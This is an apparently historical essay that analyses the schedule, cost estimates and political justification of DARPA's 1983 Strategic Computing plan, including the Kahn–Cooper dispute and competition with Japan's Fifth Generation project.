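| 80 km/h | 22.2 | 20,000 |

DARPA calculated the increase only for walking pace, putting it at "about 3 orders of magnitude", or roughly a thousandfold. It added that future vehicles would move faster, see more complex scenes and do other tasks on the way.

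Even this simple calculation shows how loosely the computing estimates were connected to the dates. The vehicle was due to drive at 10 kilometres an hour in 1985. With the rover's methods, it would have needed a computer 2,500 times faster within about two years. DARPA could set such an early date because it chose a much easier problem for the first demonstration, which was to follow an empty road rather than steer around obstacles in a corridor.

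DARPA estimated that vision would need a trillion operations a second to meet the vehicle's long-range objectives. It put the best reasonably priced machines at less than 100 million, which implies an improvement of at least 10,000 times, but the factor printed in the plan is 10⁶, or a million. The public copy of the October plan is a poor reproduction and carries a notice that many pages are illegible, so the figures written out in words are more reliable than a single raised digit. If DARPA did mean a million, it may have been comparing the trillion with a machine that performed about a million operations a second, as many laboratory computers did.

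There is a larger discrepancy between the two figures for the vehicle's vision, a trillion instructions a second and the 10 to 100 billion in the chapter on applications. The lower range seems to come from scaling up the rover's program to 60 kilometres an hour. If the rover's computer ran at a million instructions a second, running the program 15,000 times faster would take 15 billion. The National Academies describe a similar robot, Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart, which used a processor of that speed and took about 10 minutes to move each metre. Scaling up the cart's program to 60 kilometres an hour gives 10 billion, the bottom of DARPA's range.

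The trillion figure must therefore include a further factor of 10 to 100 to allow for harder scenes and extra tasks. DARPA did not show how it arrived at such a factor.

To turn any of these requirements into a date, DARPA also needed to estimate how fast computers would improve. It expected better circuits to make conventional single-processor machines at most 20 to 30 per cent faster each year. At that pace, a vehicle using the rover's methods would have reached walking speed after 27 to 39 years, and 60 kilometres an hour after 37 to 53. For the vehicle to reach 60 kilometres an hour by 1990, computers would have had to become almost four times faster every year.

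DARPA planned to get the extra speed from parallelism, with many processors working on one problem at once. It thought specialised parallel machines might run some kinds of AI program up to 10,000 times faster, and that better conventional engineering could eventually make LISP machines about 50 times faster. These gains would have been enough if the programs could use them. But commercial multiprocessors of the time had only a few processors, and DARPA acknowledged that practical experience with parallel systems was "still very limited".

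Some vision work divides easily among processors, because a computer can look for edges in every part of a picture at the same time. DARPA planned to begin there and to leave the higher-level work of interpreting a scene until researchers understood it better. That order was sensible, but it left the schedule seriously uncertain. If even 1 per cent of a program's work has to be done one step at a time, adding processors can never make the program more than 100 times faster.

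More importantly, the calculation assumed that the rover's methods would work outdoors if they ran faster, although there was already evidence that they might not. When Moravec took his cart outside, it could travel only about 15 metres before its navigation failed, most often because it tracked the edges of shadows as if they were objects. With a computer fast enough for 60 kilometres an hour, the cart would have covered that distance in less than a second but would still have made the same error.

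DARPA knew about this difficulty. It wrote that existing programs recognised objects only in "highly specific task domains", and that new ones would have to cope with shadows, partly hidden objects and objects seen from different angles. It expected this to require significant advances in how programs represented a scene and used knowledge about it. The agency could measure the shortage of computing power and compare it with past progress, but nobody had a comparable way to estimate when researchers would find better methods. The computing shortage was therefore not necessarily the problem that would take longest to solve.

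### Asking researchers for the dates

The dates came from Kahn's survey of specialists, mostly in the ARPA community. As Roland and Shiman report it, his question was about the next five or ten years with appropriate funding, which already set two of the dates, 1988 and 1993. Kahn asked what the field could do by a given time, rather than when a given capability, such as a program that recognised 10,000 words from any speaker, would exist, so respondents had to choose capabilities to fit the dates. He had used the ten-year horizon before the survey, in the spring draft. So DARPA expected its most advanced systems in 1992 and 1993 partly because the programme was going to end then.

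Kahn had also asked for answers that were ambitious but not impossible, which could mean anything from likely to barely conceivable. The October plan gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether a given goal had an even chance of being met or only a small one.

This problem grows when one goal depends on several others. The autonomous vehicle needed a vision program, a navigation program, a parallel computer and a way to make that computer small enough to carry. Suppose each had an 80 per cent chance of being ready on time, and that a delay in one had no effect on the others. The chance of having all four would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Four specialists could therefore have produced a schedule that would probably fail, even if none of them exaggerated. The true figure might have been higher, because a breakthrough or a budget cut could affect several parts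 at once. DARPA could have added spare time before each demonstration to allow for delays, but it did not describe any such allowance.

The forecasts also assumed that DARPA would get the money. Such forecasts can be honest, and the assumption was natural because the specialists were describing work that needed funding. But to judge what the funding was worth, Congress had to compare what researchers would probably achieve with it and without it, and DARPA forecast only the results with it. Some progress would have come anyway from the agency's existing computing budget and from industry. A second set of dates, assuming no new programme, would have shown how much sooner DARPA expected results with the $600 million.

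The condition also made the forecasts hard to disprove. "Appropriate" funding had no fixed amount, and DARPA had published annual figures for only three of the ten years. If a capability failed to appear in 1992, its supporters could say, perhaps correctly, that Congress had not provided enough money.

The people making the forecasts stood to benefit from them. A speech researcher who told Kahn that ten years was too short might have seen the money go to computer vision instead. This could affect the schedule without anyone lying, because researchers tend to work on problems they think they can solve, and a request for ambitious answers gives more weight to the optimistic researchers.

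Nearly anyone who understood the state of machine vision in 1983 had received DARPA's money or hoped to, so well-informed people with nothing to gain would have been difficult to find. An outsider would have had less reason to exaggerate but would also have known less. The specialists also had some reason to be careful after what Heilmeier had done to the speech researchers. Without the replies themselves, it is unclear how these pressures balanced. Shifting every date by the same number of years would be a mistake, because it would assume that all the researchers exaggerated equally.

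### DARPA's qualifications

DARPA qualified the schedule in several places. It warned that the charts were not a closed system of tasks, and it described the programme as "a dynamic process" that would change as the technology developed. It presented the applications as examples and intended to choose a final set during the first several years. An underwater vehicle might prove preferable to one on land, and a battle management system for land combat might suit the programme better than one for a carrier group. The agency was waiting for advice from the Defense Science Board before deciding.

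The milestone dates depended on the three planned applications, and DARPA had reserved the right to replace two of them. The land vehicle, for example, was the main reason for the vision schedule. Switching to an underwater vehicle, which had little use for machine vision, would have removed much of the need to recognise obstacles in complex terrain by 1990.

DARPA had good reasons to keep these options open. A research agency that refused to change its plans would waste money on approaches that had stopped working. DARPA also expected to add other AI abilities as basic research matured, and it could hardly schedule those in 1983.

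Some parts of the plan carried fewer of these qualifications. The functional objectives are short lists, each with a fiscal year and no conditions. In the executive summary, DARPA stated that it had established milestones for the machines needed in the demonstrations, and it ended by calling the goals achievable. It also marked the 1987 and 1988 budgets there as undecided. Someone who read only the summary and the lists would have learned that the funding was uncertain but would have had little reason to doubt the dates.

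### Estimating the cost from the number of research groups

DARPA based its estimate of the programme's cost on the number of research groups it would need, rather than on the price of each milestone. Experience with time-sharing, computer networks and personal computers suggested that a new technology required a "community" of at least 100 professionals, working in two or three laboratories for eight to ten years. Strategic Computing would need about ten such communities for the technology and another five to ten for applications. DARPA estimated that they would cost nearly $150 million a year around the programme's peak.

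The calculation implies between 1,500 and 2,000 professionals at $75,000 to $100,000 each per year, which would have had to cover equipment and overheads as well as salaries. DARPA reported that a second estimate, built up from the activities planned for the early years, gave a consistent result, but it did not show that calculation alongside the first. The budget allowed for at least five application communities, although DARPA had chosen only three applications. It expected to add more, and thought that perhaps half a dozen would be enough to drive all the AI functions it wanted.

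The five-year total is about $600 million in the executive summary but about $500 million in the chapter on management. The higher figure is almost certainly the intended one, because it makes the undecided budgets for 1987 and 1988 match the estimated peak. With the lower figure, they come to only about $100 million each, so spending would have fallen by a third after 1986, just when DARPA expected its spending on the technology base to be highest. The lower figure may be a misprint or left over from an earlier version.

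Pricing the programme by research groups was defensible, since nobody could cost an invention that did not yet exist. It also meant that the annual request did not depend on the milestones. DARPA could have moved the 1990 vision goal to 1995 and still needed the same number of groups at the same annual cost, though it would have had to pay them for longer. The groups were expected to last eight to ten years, close to the length of the whole programme, so DARPA may have set the final dates ten years out partly because it was used to supporting a new field for that long.

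## Kahn and Cooper on whether research can be scheduled

DARPA could have asked Congress for the same annual sums without giving a year for any result. Kahn would have preferred that, but Cooper did not think he could sell it. Both men agreed that the programme was worth the money and would lead to military uses, but they disagreed about whether anyone could predict what those uses would be and when they would arrive. Kahn later told Roland and Shiman that this was less a dispute than "a failure to come to a meeting of the minds".

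### Kahn's case against dates

Kahn's argument, as the historians report it, went roughly like this:

1. Research at the frontier goes into unknown territory, so nobody knows the results before doing it.
2. To put a date on a particular result, someone has to know the steps that lead to it and how long each will take.
3. Nobody can therefore give an honest date for a particular result of frontier research.
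4. Good researchers with enough money will still produce useful things, even though nobody can say which.
5. A funder should therefore pay for the technology base and change direction as results come in.

Kahn's favourite comparison was with Lewis and Clark, who led an American expedition to the Pacific between 1804 and 1806. He thought that asking researchers to specify applications in advance was like asking the explorers to describe what they would find before they set out. If they had already known, they would have had no reason to go. Explorers can still adjust their route as they learn the country, and Kahn wanted DARPA to do the same, pursuing the lines of research that proved promising and dropping the rest.

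The ARPANET is good evidence for the first step. Larry Roberts, who started the project at DARPA, wanted research centres to share their expensive computers, and nobody foresaw that e-mail would become the main reason to use the network. If Roberts had listed applications with target dates in 1967, he would probably have left out the most important one. Kahn's own oversight also supports his argument. Roland and Shiman find it remarkable that he overlooked the personal computer, which came on the market just as he was planning IPTO's future and eventually attracted far more research money than Strategic Computing.

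But the same history also gives Cooper some support. The ARPANET drew little enthusiasm until Kahn organised a public demonstration at a conference in October 1972. The conference date was fixed, and Kahn had the network ready in time.

The second step is too strong. Kahn's argument rules out a firm promise but not an honest estimate, because people often forecast things without knowing how they will happen, by extending a trend or giving odds. Kahn extended a trend in his spring draft when he gave dates for the speeds of computers that nobody had yet designed. For machine vision, he could have given odds by telling Congress that a program had, say, a one in four chance of recognising obstacles in complex terrain by 1990.

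Kahn also conceded more than he may have intended by making the comparison with Lewis and Clark, who did have a destination. President Jefferson had sent them to look for a practical water route to the Pacific. They reached the Pacific but found no such route, because none existed, and Jefferson could check both results. A funder may be wrong to demand a map from researchers in advance, but can still ask what their goal is and what would make them stop.

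Kahn's argument is weakest on when to abandon a project. If research is unpredictable, a project that has produced nothing in six years may be about to succeed or may never succeed, and Roland and Shiman ask how anyone would tell the difference. IPTO left this to its managers, who competed with one another for money, kept comparing their projects with others they could fund, and by their own accounts dropped the failures ruthlessly. This can work well if the managers are good, but it leaves the decision to people who are close to the researchers and gives Congress nothing to check. The leading university centres submitted a budget to IPTO each year, and the office sometimes rewrote these budgets in terms that Congress wanted to hear. Cooper called this kind of funding a "level of effort activity", in which the money supports a certain amount of work on a subject without buying any particular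 result.

### Cooper's case for dates

Cooper started from the position of Congress, which would have to pay for the plan and had other uses for $600 million at a time when the national debt was growing. Members would want to know what the country would get, how to tell whether the work was going well, and when it would be finished. They could learn none of this from the phrase "technology base", but they could at least judge a project to build a machine that would help a pilot by a certain year. Roland and Shiman give this reasoning in their own words, not Cooper's, so some of its sharpness may be theirs.

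The strongest point in Cooper's favour is that setting a date for a goal, such as a talking computer, lets others see whether the agency has met it. This only helps if somebody checks. By the time the last milestones fell due in 1993, DARPA had redirected the programme towards high-performance computing. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, noticed the change that year, but Congress did not ask DARPA to account for the original goals.

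Cooper had run a NASA centre in the 1970s, and Kahn's group thought he wanted to manage computing research like the Apollo programme. NASA had chosen a difficult goal that current or foreseeable technology could reach, worked out the steps, and given each one a date. Roland and Shiman accept that this worked for Apollo because the components were available or within reach. When one fell behind, NASA could put more money and engineers on it. DARPA still had to invent some of the components it needed, and extra money does not reliably produce an invention by a given year.

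This contrast is slightly overstated, since nobody had landed on the moon before either, and Apollo's engineers had many problems to solve. But they could calculate from known physics how much thrust a rocket needed and test whether an engine produced enough. DARPA could do something similar for a computer's speed, but not for a program's understanding of a scene.

Apollo's goal was also political. Roland and Shiman write that when President Kennedy was looking for a bold project, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested the desalination of seawater. Kennedy replied that Wiesner was a great scientist but a lousy politician, and chose the moon. The historians put Kahn on the side of desalination and Cooper on the side of the moon. Yet NASA met Kennedy's deadline. A date chosen for political reasons can therefore turn out to be right, so whether the dates in the October plan were wrong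 depends on the technology, not on whether politics influenced them.

Cooper also knew from experience how slowly a NASA project could move. In January 1977, when he was running Goddard, a group of engineers asked him to develop a computer with many processors to process spacecraft images. He agreed within a week and promised to double their staff and multiply their budget by five. The request for proposals took a year to clear the bureaucracy, and the study phase began ten months later. NASA awarded the contract to build the machine in December 1979 and received it on 2 May 1983, less than six months before the date on the October plan. Cooper blamed the bureaucracy and meant to do better at DARPA. But one computer had taken more than six years, and the October plan called for several new kinds of computer as well as the AI programs to run on them.

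Roland and Shiman identify another difficulty with starting from applications. The manager of the autonomous vehicle had to begin designing it before researchers had produced the computers and vision programs it would use. If he could rely on them to deliver on time, their research was probably not very ambitious. Otherwise, he needed existing technology as a fallback, and the vehicle would then do little to stimulate the development of new technology. A designer can partly address this by leaving room for a faster computer, but it is much harder to leave room for a method that nobody has thought of.

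Deadlines can also distort the work. Gwern Branwen's *ARPA and SCI* (2018), a review of Roland and Shiman's book, quotes their account of Martin Marietta, the company that built the vehicle. Its engineers increasingly worked on the specific abilities they needed for the next milestone at the expense of more general ones. An observer worried that the demonstrations were encouraging the company to cut corners, for example by using a vision program that assumed the ground was flat. That assumption could work in a demonstration on a road but would be of little use across rough country.

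### "For public consumption"

In his May 1994 interview, Cooper told the historians, "The plan was for public consumption, not for private management." He was describing how Kahn ran the programme. He said that Kahn kept its whole structure in his head, down to the individual tasks, and never wrote it down. Cooper said they had tried to turn the plan into a management document, but Kahn's style made that impossible. He thought the programme had probably needed one to succeed completely. Cooper seems to have been regretting that nobody managed by the plan, not admitting that DARPA never believed its dates.

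Kahn had described himself in similar terms in a March 1989 interview that Roland and Shiman quote. He said that he liked to formulate a project and run it himself, because he and his colleagues could not yet explain their aims clearly enough to put them on paper. He did share a grid for choosing computer projects with colleagues. It set types of computer against levels of funding, from $50,000 for an exploratory study to more than $1 million for a working machine, but did not show time. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Robert E. Kahn*, he explained how DARPA made its contracts and budgets.

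Conway took a third view. She told the historians that the plan had sketched "a landscape of possibilities" and that the next job was to plot a course across it. She wanted far more coordination than Kahn did, but she didn't consider the published plan the finished schedule either.

DARPA's actions after publication fit these accounts. Each programme manager wrote a separate, more detailed plan and presented it to Cooper at monthly meetings. The agency had so little experience with expert systems that it sent its contractor BDM to ask ten manufacturers how long their existing products had taken to build. The question was sensible, but DARPA had already published targets for expert systems much larger and faster than any of those products.

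The dates in the October plan therefore show what DARPA was willing to tell Congress, on the advice of specialists who had assumed full funding, rather than what its managers privately expected. The managers' later plans and contracts are better evidence of their expectations. The dates still mattered in practice, because the milestones shaped what the engineers at Martin Marietta worked on.

Roland and Shiman compare the programme with the Polaris and Atlas missile projects, whose famous planning techniques were more useful for impressing Congress than for managing the work. The United States still built both missiles, so a schedule written for show is little evidence of whether the technology will work.

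### Later defences and criticisms

The Good Science Project defends Cooper in its case study of the three applications. It argues that he understood how uncertain research was, but also saw that DARPA would have to make this kind of pitch to get a larger computing budget. Naming applications gave politicians a clear idea of what they were buying and could help steer the research. It concludes that Kahn and Cooper "both had good points".

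The pilot's associate is the essay's main example. The October plan described it vaguely, so DARPA first paid for studies, which found that five expert systems working together could probably do the job. Development began in 1986, with $8.8 million from DARPA for McDonnell Aircraft and $13.2 million for Lockheed. Both companies were willing to pay half the development costs, hoping for an advantage in bidding to build the air force's next fighter. In March 1988, Lockheed's system flew a simulated mission in which it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned as the situation changed and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing, but the team had expected a slow start and was counting on faster computers.

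The named application helped here. It gave the air force a specific system to want and the companies a reason to spend their own money, which a "technology base" would probably not have done. But the schedule that worked was short. The contractors planned several demonstrations over about three years, after the studies had established what the system would contain, whereas in 1983 DARPA was naming years as distant as 1992 and 1993. The next stage failed despite its short schedule. After the 1988 demonstration, the air force hoped to have a system ready for its aircraft within three years, but the project ended without producing one.

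There is less evidence that the applications steered the research. The Good Science Project notes that the managers of the pilot's associate had no authority over the managers of the speech and computer research they depended on. It also reports that the system needed a vocabulary of at least about 50 words in cockpit noise, whereas the October plan had called for 100 words in 1986 and 200 in 1989. Pilots would presumably have welcomed the extra words, but the planned figures do not seem to have been based on the minimum the cockpit required.

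Branwen thinks the managers mattered much less than either side supposed, because only some of the technologies were ready in the 1980s. DARPA got its faster chips and parallel computers, but not expert systems that could use them, because those systems stopped improving long before they reached the size DARPA wanted. In Branwen's view, an agency as small as DARPA can only "surf", exploiting technologies as they mature and filling gaps that others have left.

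Branwen's view is closer to Kahn's position than to Cooper's, and Roland and Shiman also write that Kahn's appraisal "looks more realistic in retrospect". Branwen draws on their book, so the two judgements are not independent. They also don't completely vindicate Kahn, who had argued that AI was ready. A ripe technology is also much easier to recognise afterwards. Calling expert systems unripe because they failed explains nothing unless DARPA could have seen some sign of it in 1983. Branwen suggests that one sign might be whether a technique keeps improving with more computing power. DARPA could have tried to test that on a small scale before it set dates for programs with tens of thousands of rules.

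The best support for Kahn is DART, a program for planning military transport that was not among the three applications in the October plan. It helped the United States move its forces in the Gulf War of 1991. Roland and Shiman report a claim that this alone justified everything the programme had spent on AI. Branwen cites a bolder claim by Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, that DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's investment in AI within a few months. Reis had an obvious interest in a high figure, but even if the true savings were far smaller, DARPA got a valuable result that it had not scheduled.

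### How far to trust the recollections

Kahn has had more chances than Cooper to give his side. In addition to the interviews in 1989 and the 1990s, he recorded the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert Kahn* (2006) to mark his selection as a fellow of the museum. Because the occasion was a celebration and the interviewer was Cerf, an old collaborator, Kahn was less likely to face hard questions about a programme that missed its main goal.

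Kahn's former colleagues also told stories that made NASA's methods look bad. In one, Charles Buffalano, who had worked for Cooper at Goddard, took Kahn and Keith Uncapher, a DARPA contractor, there to learn how to manage large projects. Goddard's chief scientist asked them to explain DARPA's system first, then told them it was obviously better than his own. Roland and Shiman heard this story from Uncapher, and Buffalano might have told it differently. Another manager, Paul Losleben, recalled with some glee in 1994 that Cooper used to hold up the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror turned out to be faulty, as a model. But NASA launched Hubble in 1990, five years after Cooper left DARPA, so nobody could have made that objection at the time.

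The documents of 1982 and 1983 are better evidence. In his first draft, Kahn scheduled when AI research would start but not when it would produce results, so his objection to dates came before people were disappointed with the programme. But the same papers make it hard to see him as a scientist overruled by a salesman, a picture Roland and Shiman encourage by titling their first two chapters "Robert Kahn: Visionary" and "Robert Cooper: Salesman". In the spring draft, Kahn set a goal of making computers run the functions of intelligent military systems 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. One colleague joked that people might as well hand Kahn the money when he came through the door, since he would persuade them in the end. Cooper had a doctorate in electrical engineering from MIT and, according to Roland and Shiman, accepted in principle that researchers knew best where to turn next.

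Each man's view of research also suited his position. Kahn's approach would have given his university colleagues money without deadlines. Cooper needed Congress to approve a large new programme during his four years in office, and dates helped him win that approval. When Roland and Shiman wrote that Kahn was asking for an act of faith, he corrected them: "not quite—it was a carrot". The remark is unclear, but he may have meant that the prospect of useful applications was there to attract funders. If so, he and Cooper differed mainly over how specific that prospect had to be. Kahn believed that nobody could honestly schedule this kind of research, but he wanted the programme enough to supply dates when Cooper insisted.

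## Competition with Japan in the case put to Congress

The dates in the October plan showed Congress when to expect results, but not why it should start funding the work at once. Cooper justified the urgency by pointing to Japan, whose government had announced its own ten-year programme for intelligent computers. He later said he had never considered the Japanese a serious threat, but some of his colleagues did, as did congressional staff whose support he needed.

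### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the Fifth Generation project in October 1981. John McCarthy (1983), the Stanford researcher who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", described it calmly in a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*. He credited the idea to Kazuhiro Fuchi of a Japanese government laboratory, who had borrowed about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from the leading computer companies for three years. The project was to spend about ten years designing highly parallel computers for logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. Many of the ideas came from France, Britain and MIT, and the project held open conferences in English and welcomed foreign visitors.

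McCarthy considered the parallel machines "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that the Japanese would build them. He was much less hopeful about their larger aim of making intelligent processing of knowledge the main use of computers. Some of what this required, such as common-sense reasoning, depended on scientific discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited the project and asked, he learned that nobody was working on common sense.

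The same objection applied to DARPA. Less than two months after McCarthy's draft, DARPA's October plan listed the mechanising of "common sense" among the recent advances the agency could exploit. McCarthy's scepticism is more persuasive because he had run a DARPA-funded laboratory and would probably have gained from an American response to Japan.

### Japan in the drafts and the October plan

Kahn relied on Japan most heavily in his first draft, of September 1982. He opened with the value of computers in recent fighting in the Middle East and the Falklands, but did not develop the point. According to Roland and Shiman, he cited competition with Japan to justify the level of spending. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on "generic AI based technology" and aimed to lead the world in computers by the 1990s. Japanese firms had overtaken American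 firms in memory chips within a decade, and Kahn warned that the same could happen in AI, "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

That phrase was an exaggeration. Roland and Shiman judge that the United States was clearly ahead in nearly every important area of computer research and development. Kahn's spending comparison is also hard to reconcile with Fuchi's forty researchers. By October 1983 DARPA was planning for 1,500 to 2,000 professionals, about forty to fifty times as many. The real gap was smaller because Japanese manufacturers were also doing their own work. McCarthy thought the Japanese project was a tiny part of the country's computer effort.

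In the spring draft of 1983, Kahn replaced Japan with the Soviet Union, although he still described the programme as "a fifth generation activity". He was trying to satisfy Cooper's demand for military uses, and the Soviet Union suited that purpose better because Japan was an ally. Soviet forces were larger than American ones, which was a reason to want better weapons. But the Soviet Union was well behind in computing, so it gave DARPA little reason to hurry, whereas Japan was a rival in that field.

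DARPA named neither Japan nor the Soviet Union in the executive summary or introduction of the October plan. It wrote of "massed forces" and "superior numbers", which readers in 1983 would have taken to mean the Soviet Union. Japan's influence is visible only indirectly. The subtitle includes the phrase "New-Generation Computing Technology", which Roland and Shiman read as an American answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, and DARPA repeatedly cited gains in "economic strength" as well as security.

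The natural place to mention the Japanese project was Appendix V, a single paragraph on related programmes "within the United States and abroad". DARPA said there that it had reviewed such programmes and compiled a list, but restricted the list to people with security clearances because many entries involved commercial secrets or classified military work. The Fifth Generation project was neither secret nor military, so DARPA could have named it without revealing anything. Perhaps the agency wanted to avoid offending an ally, or thought a defence programme should rest on a military argument.

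### The hearings of 1983

Before Cooper took the programme to Congress, he and Kahn sat on a White House panel about supercomputers, the fastest machines for scientific calculation. CIA's *Supercomputers* (1983), a file of memos and briefing papers, includes the panel's instructions. In January 1983 the panel agreed to report what the government should do, "if anything", about Japan's declared aim of leading the world in such machines. Japan did not yet lead in this field. A partial inventory in the file lists 61 supercomputers installed or on order, all American models, including 42 in the United States and two in Japan.

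Other agencies also thought federal action was needed. The Energy Department wrote that its laboratories needed computers at least 200 times more powerful by the end of the decade, and it expected American manufacturers to fall far short unless development efforts increased greatly. Like DARPA, it was describing what more money would achieve in a field where it stood to benefit.

An official on the Intelligence Community Staff, who favoured a forceful response, wrote in a memo that Cooper had taken a "singular position" and added, "I cannot support his views and in fact I cannot even explain them." The official did not describe those views. But in June Cooper told a House hearing that existing supercomputers were built for "number crunching" and that the military had little use for them. He wanted machines that could manipulate symbols and run AI programs. If he had made the same argument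 in the winter, it could have baffled officials whose agencies used supercomputers to break codes and design nuclear weapons.

In April, Cooper discussed his request for $50 million with the House Armed Services Committee. Anthony Battista, a leading member of its staff, complained that the administration, and DARPA in particular, seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Roland and Shiman quote him as saying that the Japanese were "invading our microelectronics industry in Silicon Valley". He told Cooper to look at what they had done to American carmakers, saw every sign that computers would be next, and recommended spending "a substantially higher" amount than Cooper had requested.

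Budget officials rarely hear that they have asked for too little. The exchange also shows that Congress did not get its fear of Japan from Cooper alone, because Battista was pressing it on him. Cooper may have made the argument in private to other members of Congress and their aides, but Battista already believed it.

Battista's reasoning had a gap, though. Japanese companies had won markets for cars and memory chips largely by manufacturing well, which reassured some Americans because leadership in computer science depended on basic research. Success in memory chips was good evidence that Japan could make the components of a fifth-generation computer, but weaker evidence that it could invent the programs. Japan's success was also a better argument for helping American chip-makers than for building an autonomous land vehicle, unless the vehicle produced technology that industry could use.

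Cooper testified on supercomputers at a two-day hearing in June, published as the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computers and their role in energy research* (1983). Speakers from industry, universities and government discussed whether federal involvement helped or hindered computer development. One argument was that companies had to cooperate on general research to keep the country competitive with Japan.

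Two weeks later, on 29 and 30 June, the House Committee on Science and Technology held a hearing, published as *Japanese technological advances and possible United States responses using research joint ventures* (1984). The main advocate of an AI response was Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher whose papers include the spring draft. "The era of reasoning machines is inevitable," he told the members, and he called it "the manifest destiny of computing". He recommended DARPA, which he compared to MITI, as one of the agencies that could answer the Japanese. Cooper also testified. The pages that Roland and Shiman cite for his remarks fall within those for Feigenbaum's, so the two men probably appeared together.

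### Feigenbaum's book

Feigenbaum had just published *The Fifth Generation* with the writer Pamela McCorduck. McCarthy reduced the book to two claims: that "knowledge engineering", the building of expert systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would be in deep trouble without an organised effort to compete. The first claim was itself a ten-year technology forecast. The book's predictions also extended well beyond expert systems, to robot companions for old people. The New York Review of Books quoted the sentence "The geriatric robot is wonderful" from that prediction.

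Creative Computing (1984) printed a version of the economic argument that compared the AI of the day to the cars of 1890, which were handmade and hard to use but already recognisably cars. In this comparison, the Japanese were about to mass-produce AI, as Henry Ford had done with cars.

The comparison with Ford was reasonable for expert systems, which some companies were already paying for, but misleading for the rest of AI. Cars already ran when Ford began mass-producing them, whereas nobody in 1983 knew how to make a program understand an ordinary conversation or recognise objects reliably outdoors. Skill at mass production would have given a country no special advantage in solving those problems.

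Feigenbaum knew the Japanese project unusually well and had visited it. He also stood to gain a good deal from an American response. DARPA had long funded his research, and he had helped found two expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, that later won Strategic Computing contracts. In a revised edition of their book, he and McCorduck singled out Strategic Computing as an especially appropriate answer to Japan. Many computer scientists dismissed him as "chicken little".

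Roland and Shiman attribute much of the alarm in Congress to the book. They may be right about the general mood, but Feigenbaum's testimony probably had less effect on DARPA's budget. He testified to the Committee on Science and Technology, which did not authorise defence spending. Battista, whose committee did, had asked for more money two months earlier. Battista's concern about Japan could have come from earlier publicity or from watching what had happened to the car industry.

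### What Cooper and Kahn believed

Cooper and Kahn both went to Japan to look at the project and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind the United States in computing and AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper thought that Japan's main motive was machine translation, because its language put it at a disadvantage in dealing with the West. But he saw the project as useful for getting money. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland and Shiman, adding that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. He claimed to have made the trip to collect material for the argument.

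This account dates from 1994, after the Fifth Generation project had ended without producing the intelligent computers it was known for promising. Admitting to having feared it would have been embarrassing by then, and Cooper may also have enjoyed presenting himself as the man who had outwitted Congress. But two documents from early 1983 partly support him. Battista thought DARPA sounded indifferent to Japan, and the intelligence official found Cooper's position on a panel about Japan inexplicable. These reactions suggest that Cooper was not frightened of the Japanese, though neither document records what he thought of the Fifth Generation project.

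Cooper said he made the argument about Japan in private conversations, so he probably used it more often than the printed record shows. That the main public sections of the October plan don't mention Japan is therefore weak evidence that the argument was unimportant in selling the plan. Peter Denning, a former president of the main American society of computer scientists, thought DARPA had sold the research "by playing on feelings about Japan and Germany catching up with us" and won the Pentagon's support with visions of new weapons.

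Kahn's position is less clear. Japan was his main argument in a September 1982 document for budget officials, and the historians count the Fifth Generation project among his influences. But they also write that he had little conviction about the threat by the time DARPA was promoting the programme. Perhaps the trip changed his mind. He may also have believed that the United States was ahead but worried that it would lose its lead, as he had argued in his first draft.

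Neither man needed to lie to make the argument, because Japan had announced the project and had overtaken American firms in memory chips. But Cooper apparently left out his own judgement that the Japanese project would not succeed. A member of Congress would have wanted to know that, since Cooper had seen the project for himself and was asking for money to compete with it.

### Those who took the threat seriously

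Michael Dertouzos, director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, was alarmed as soon as he heard about the Japanese plan. "I got on the horn and started screaming," he recalled. He wrote to the heads of computer companies, visited the Defense Science Board and began working with Cooper and Kahn. He believed that the Japanese had modelled their project on MIT's research into multiprocessor computers. He feared that they would be better than Americans at turning that research into products, and Japan's record gave him good reason to.

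Dertouzos's laboratory depended on DARPA, so he had an interest in the outcome too. The computer companies' response is better evidence that the concern was sincere, because they spent their own money. Partly in answer to Dertouzos, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in early 1982. They formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which opened in September 1983 with nineteen members. Each paid $150,000 to join, and later members paid $1 million. Members also contributed to the cost of particular projects. The company's research included computer architecture and software, which were also central to Strategic Computing.

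Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, was also worried about competition from Japan. Roland and Shiman, relying on an interview with Kahn, describe him as "particularly exercised" by the Fifth Generation project. DeLauer supported Strategic Computing early on, so genuine concern about Japan may have helped the programme inside the Pentagon even if Cooper did not share it.

Paul Losleben, a former DARPA manager, told the historians in 1994 that, whatever the "party line", Strategic Computing "would never have happened" without the Fifth Generation project. He was in a position to know how colleagues talked about Japan, but nobody can test his claim about what would have happened otherwise. Kahn had wanted a larger computing budget since 1979, two years before MITI's announcement, and Reagan's military build-up would have given him an opportunity anyway. Without Japan, he might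 have won a smaller programme or had to wait longer for it.

### Whether Japan explains the dates

The amount requested barely changed when Kahn replaced Japan with the Soviet Union in his argument, so he probably did not base it on Japanese spending. Competition with Japan more plausibly explains why Congress accepted the request so readily. Battista would have supported a larger request, and in the first year DARPA was able to spend almost everything it had asked for. But the effect of Japanese competition is hard to separate from DARPA's good reputation and the appeal of the military applications.

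DARPA's ten-year span matches Japan's, but the order of the drafts suggests that it was not copied. MITI announced a ten-year project in 1981, and by the spring of 1983 DARPA had a ten-year programme that Kahn associated with the fifth generation. In September 1982, however, when Kahn relied most on Japan, he proposed six years. He moved to ten in the draft that replaced Japan with the Soviet Union. DARPA also had its own reason for the longer period, since it believed that a new research community needed eight to ten years of support. The match only suggests a Japanese influence, particularly as ten years is a common length for a government plan.

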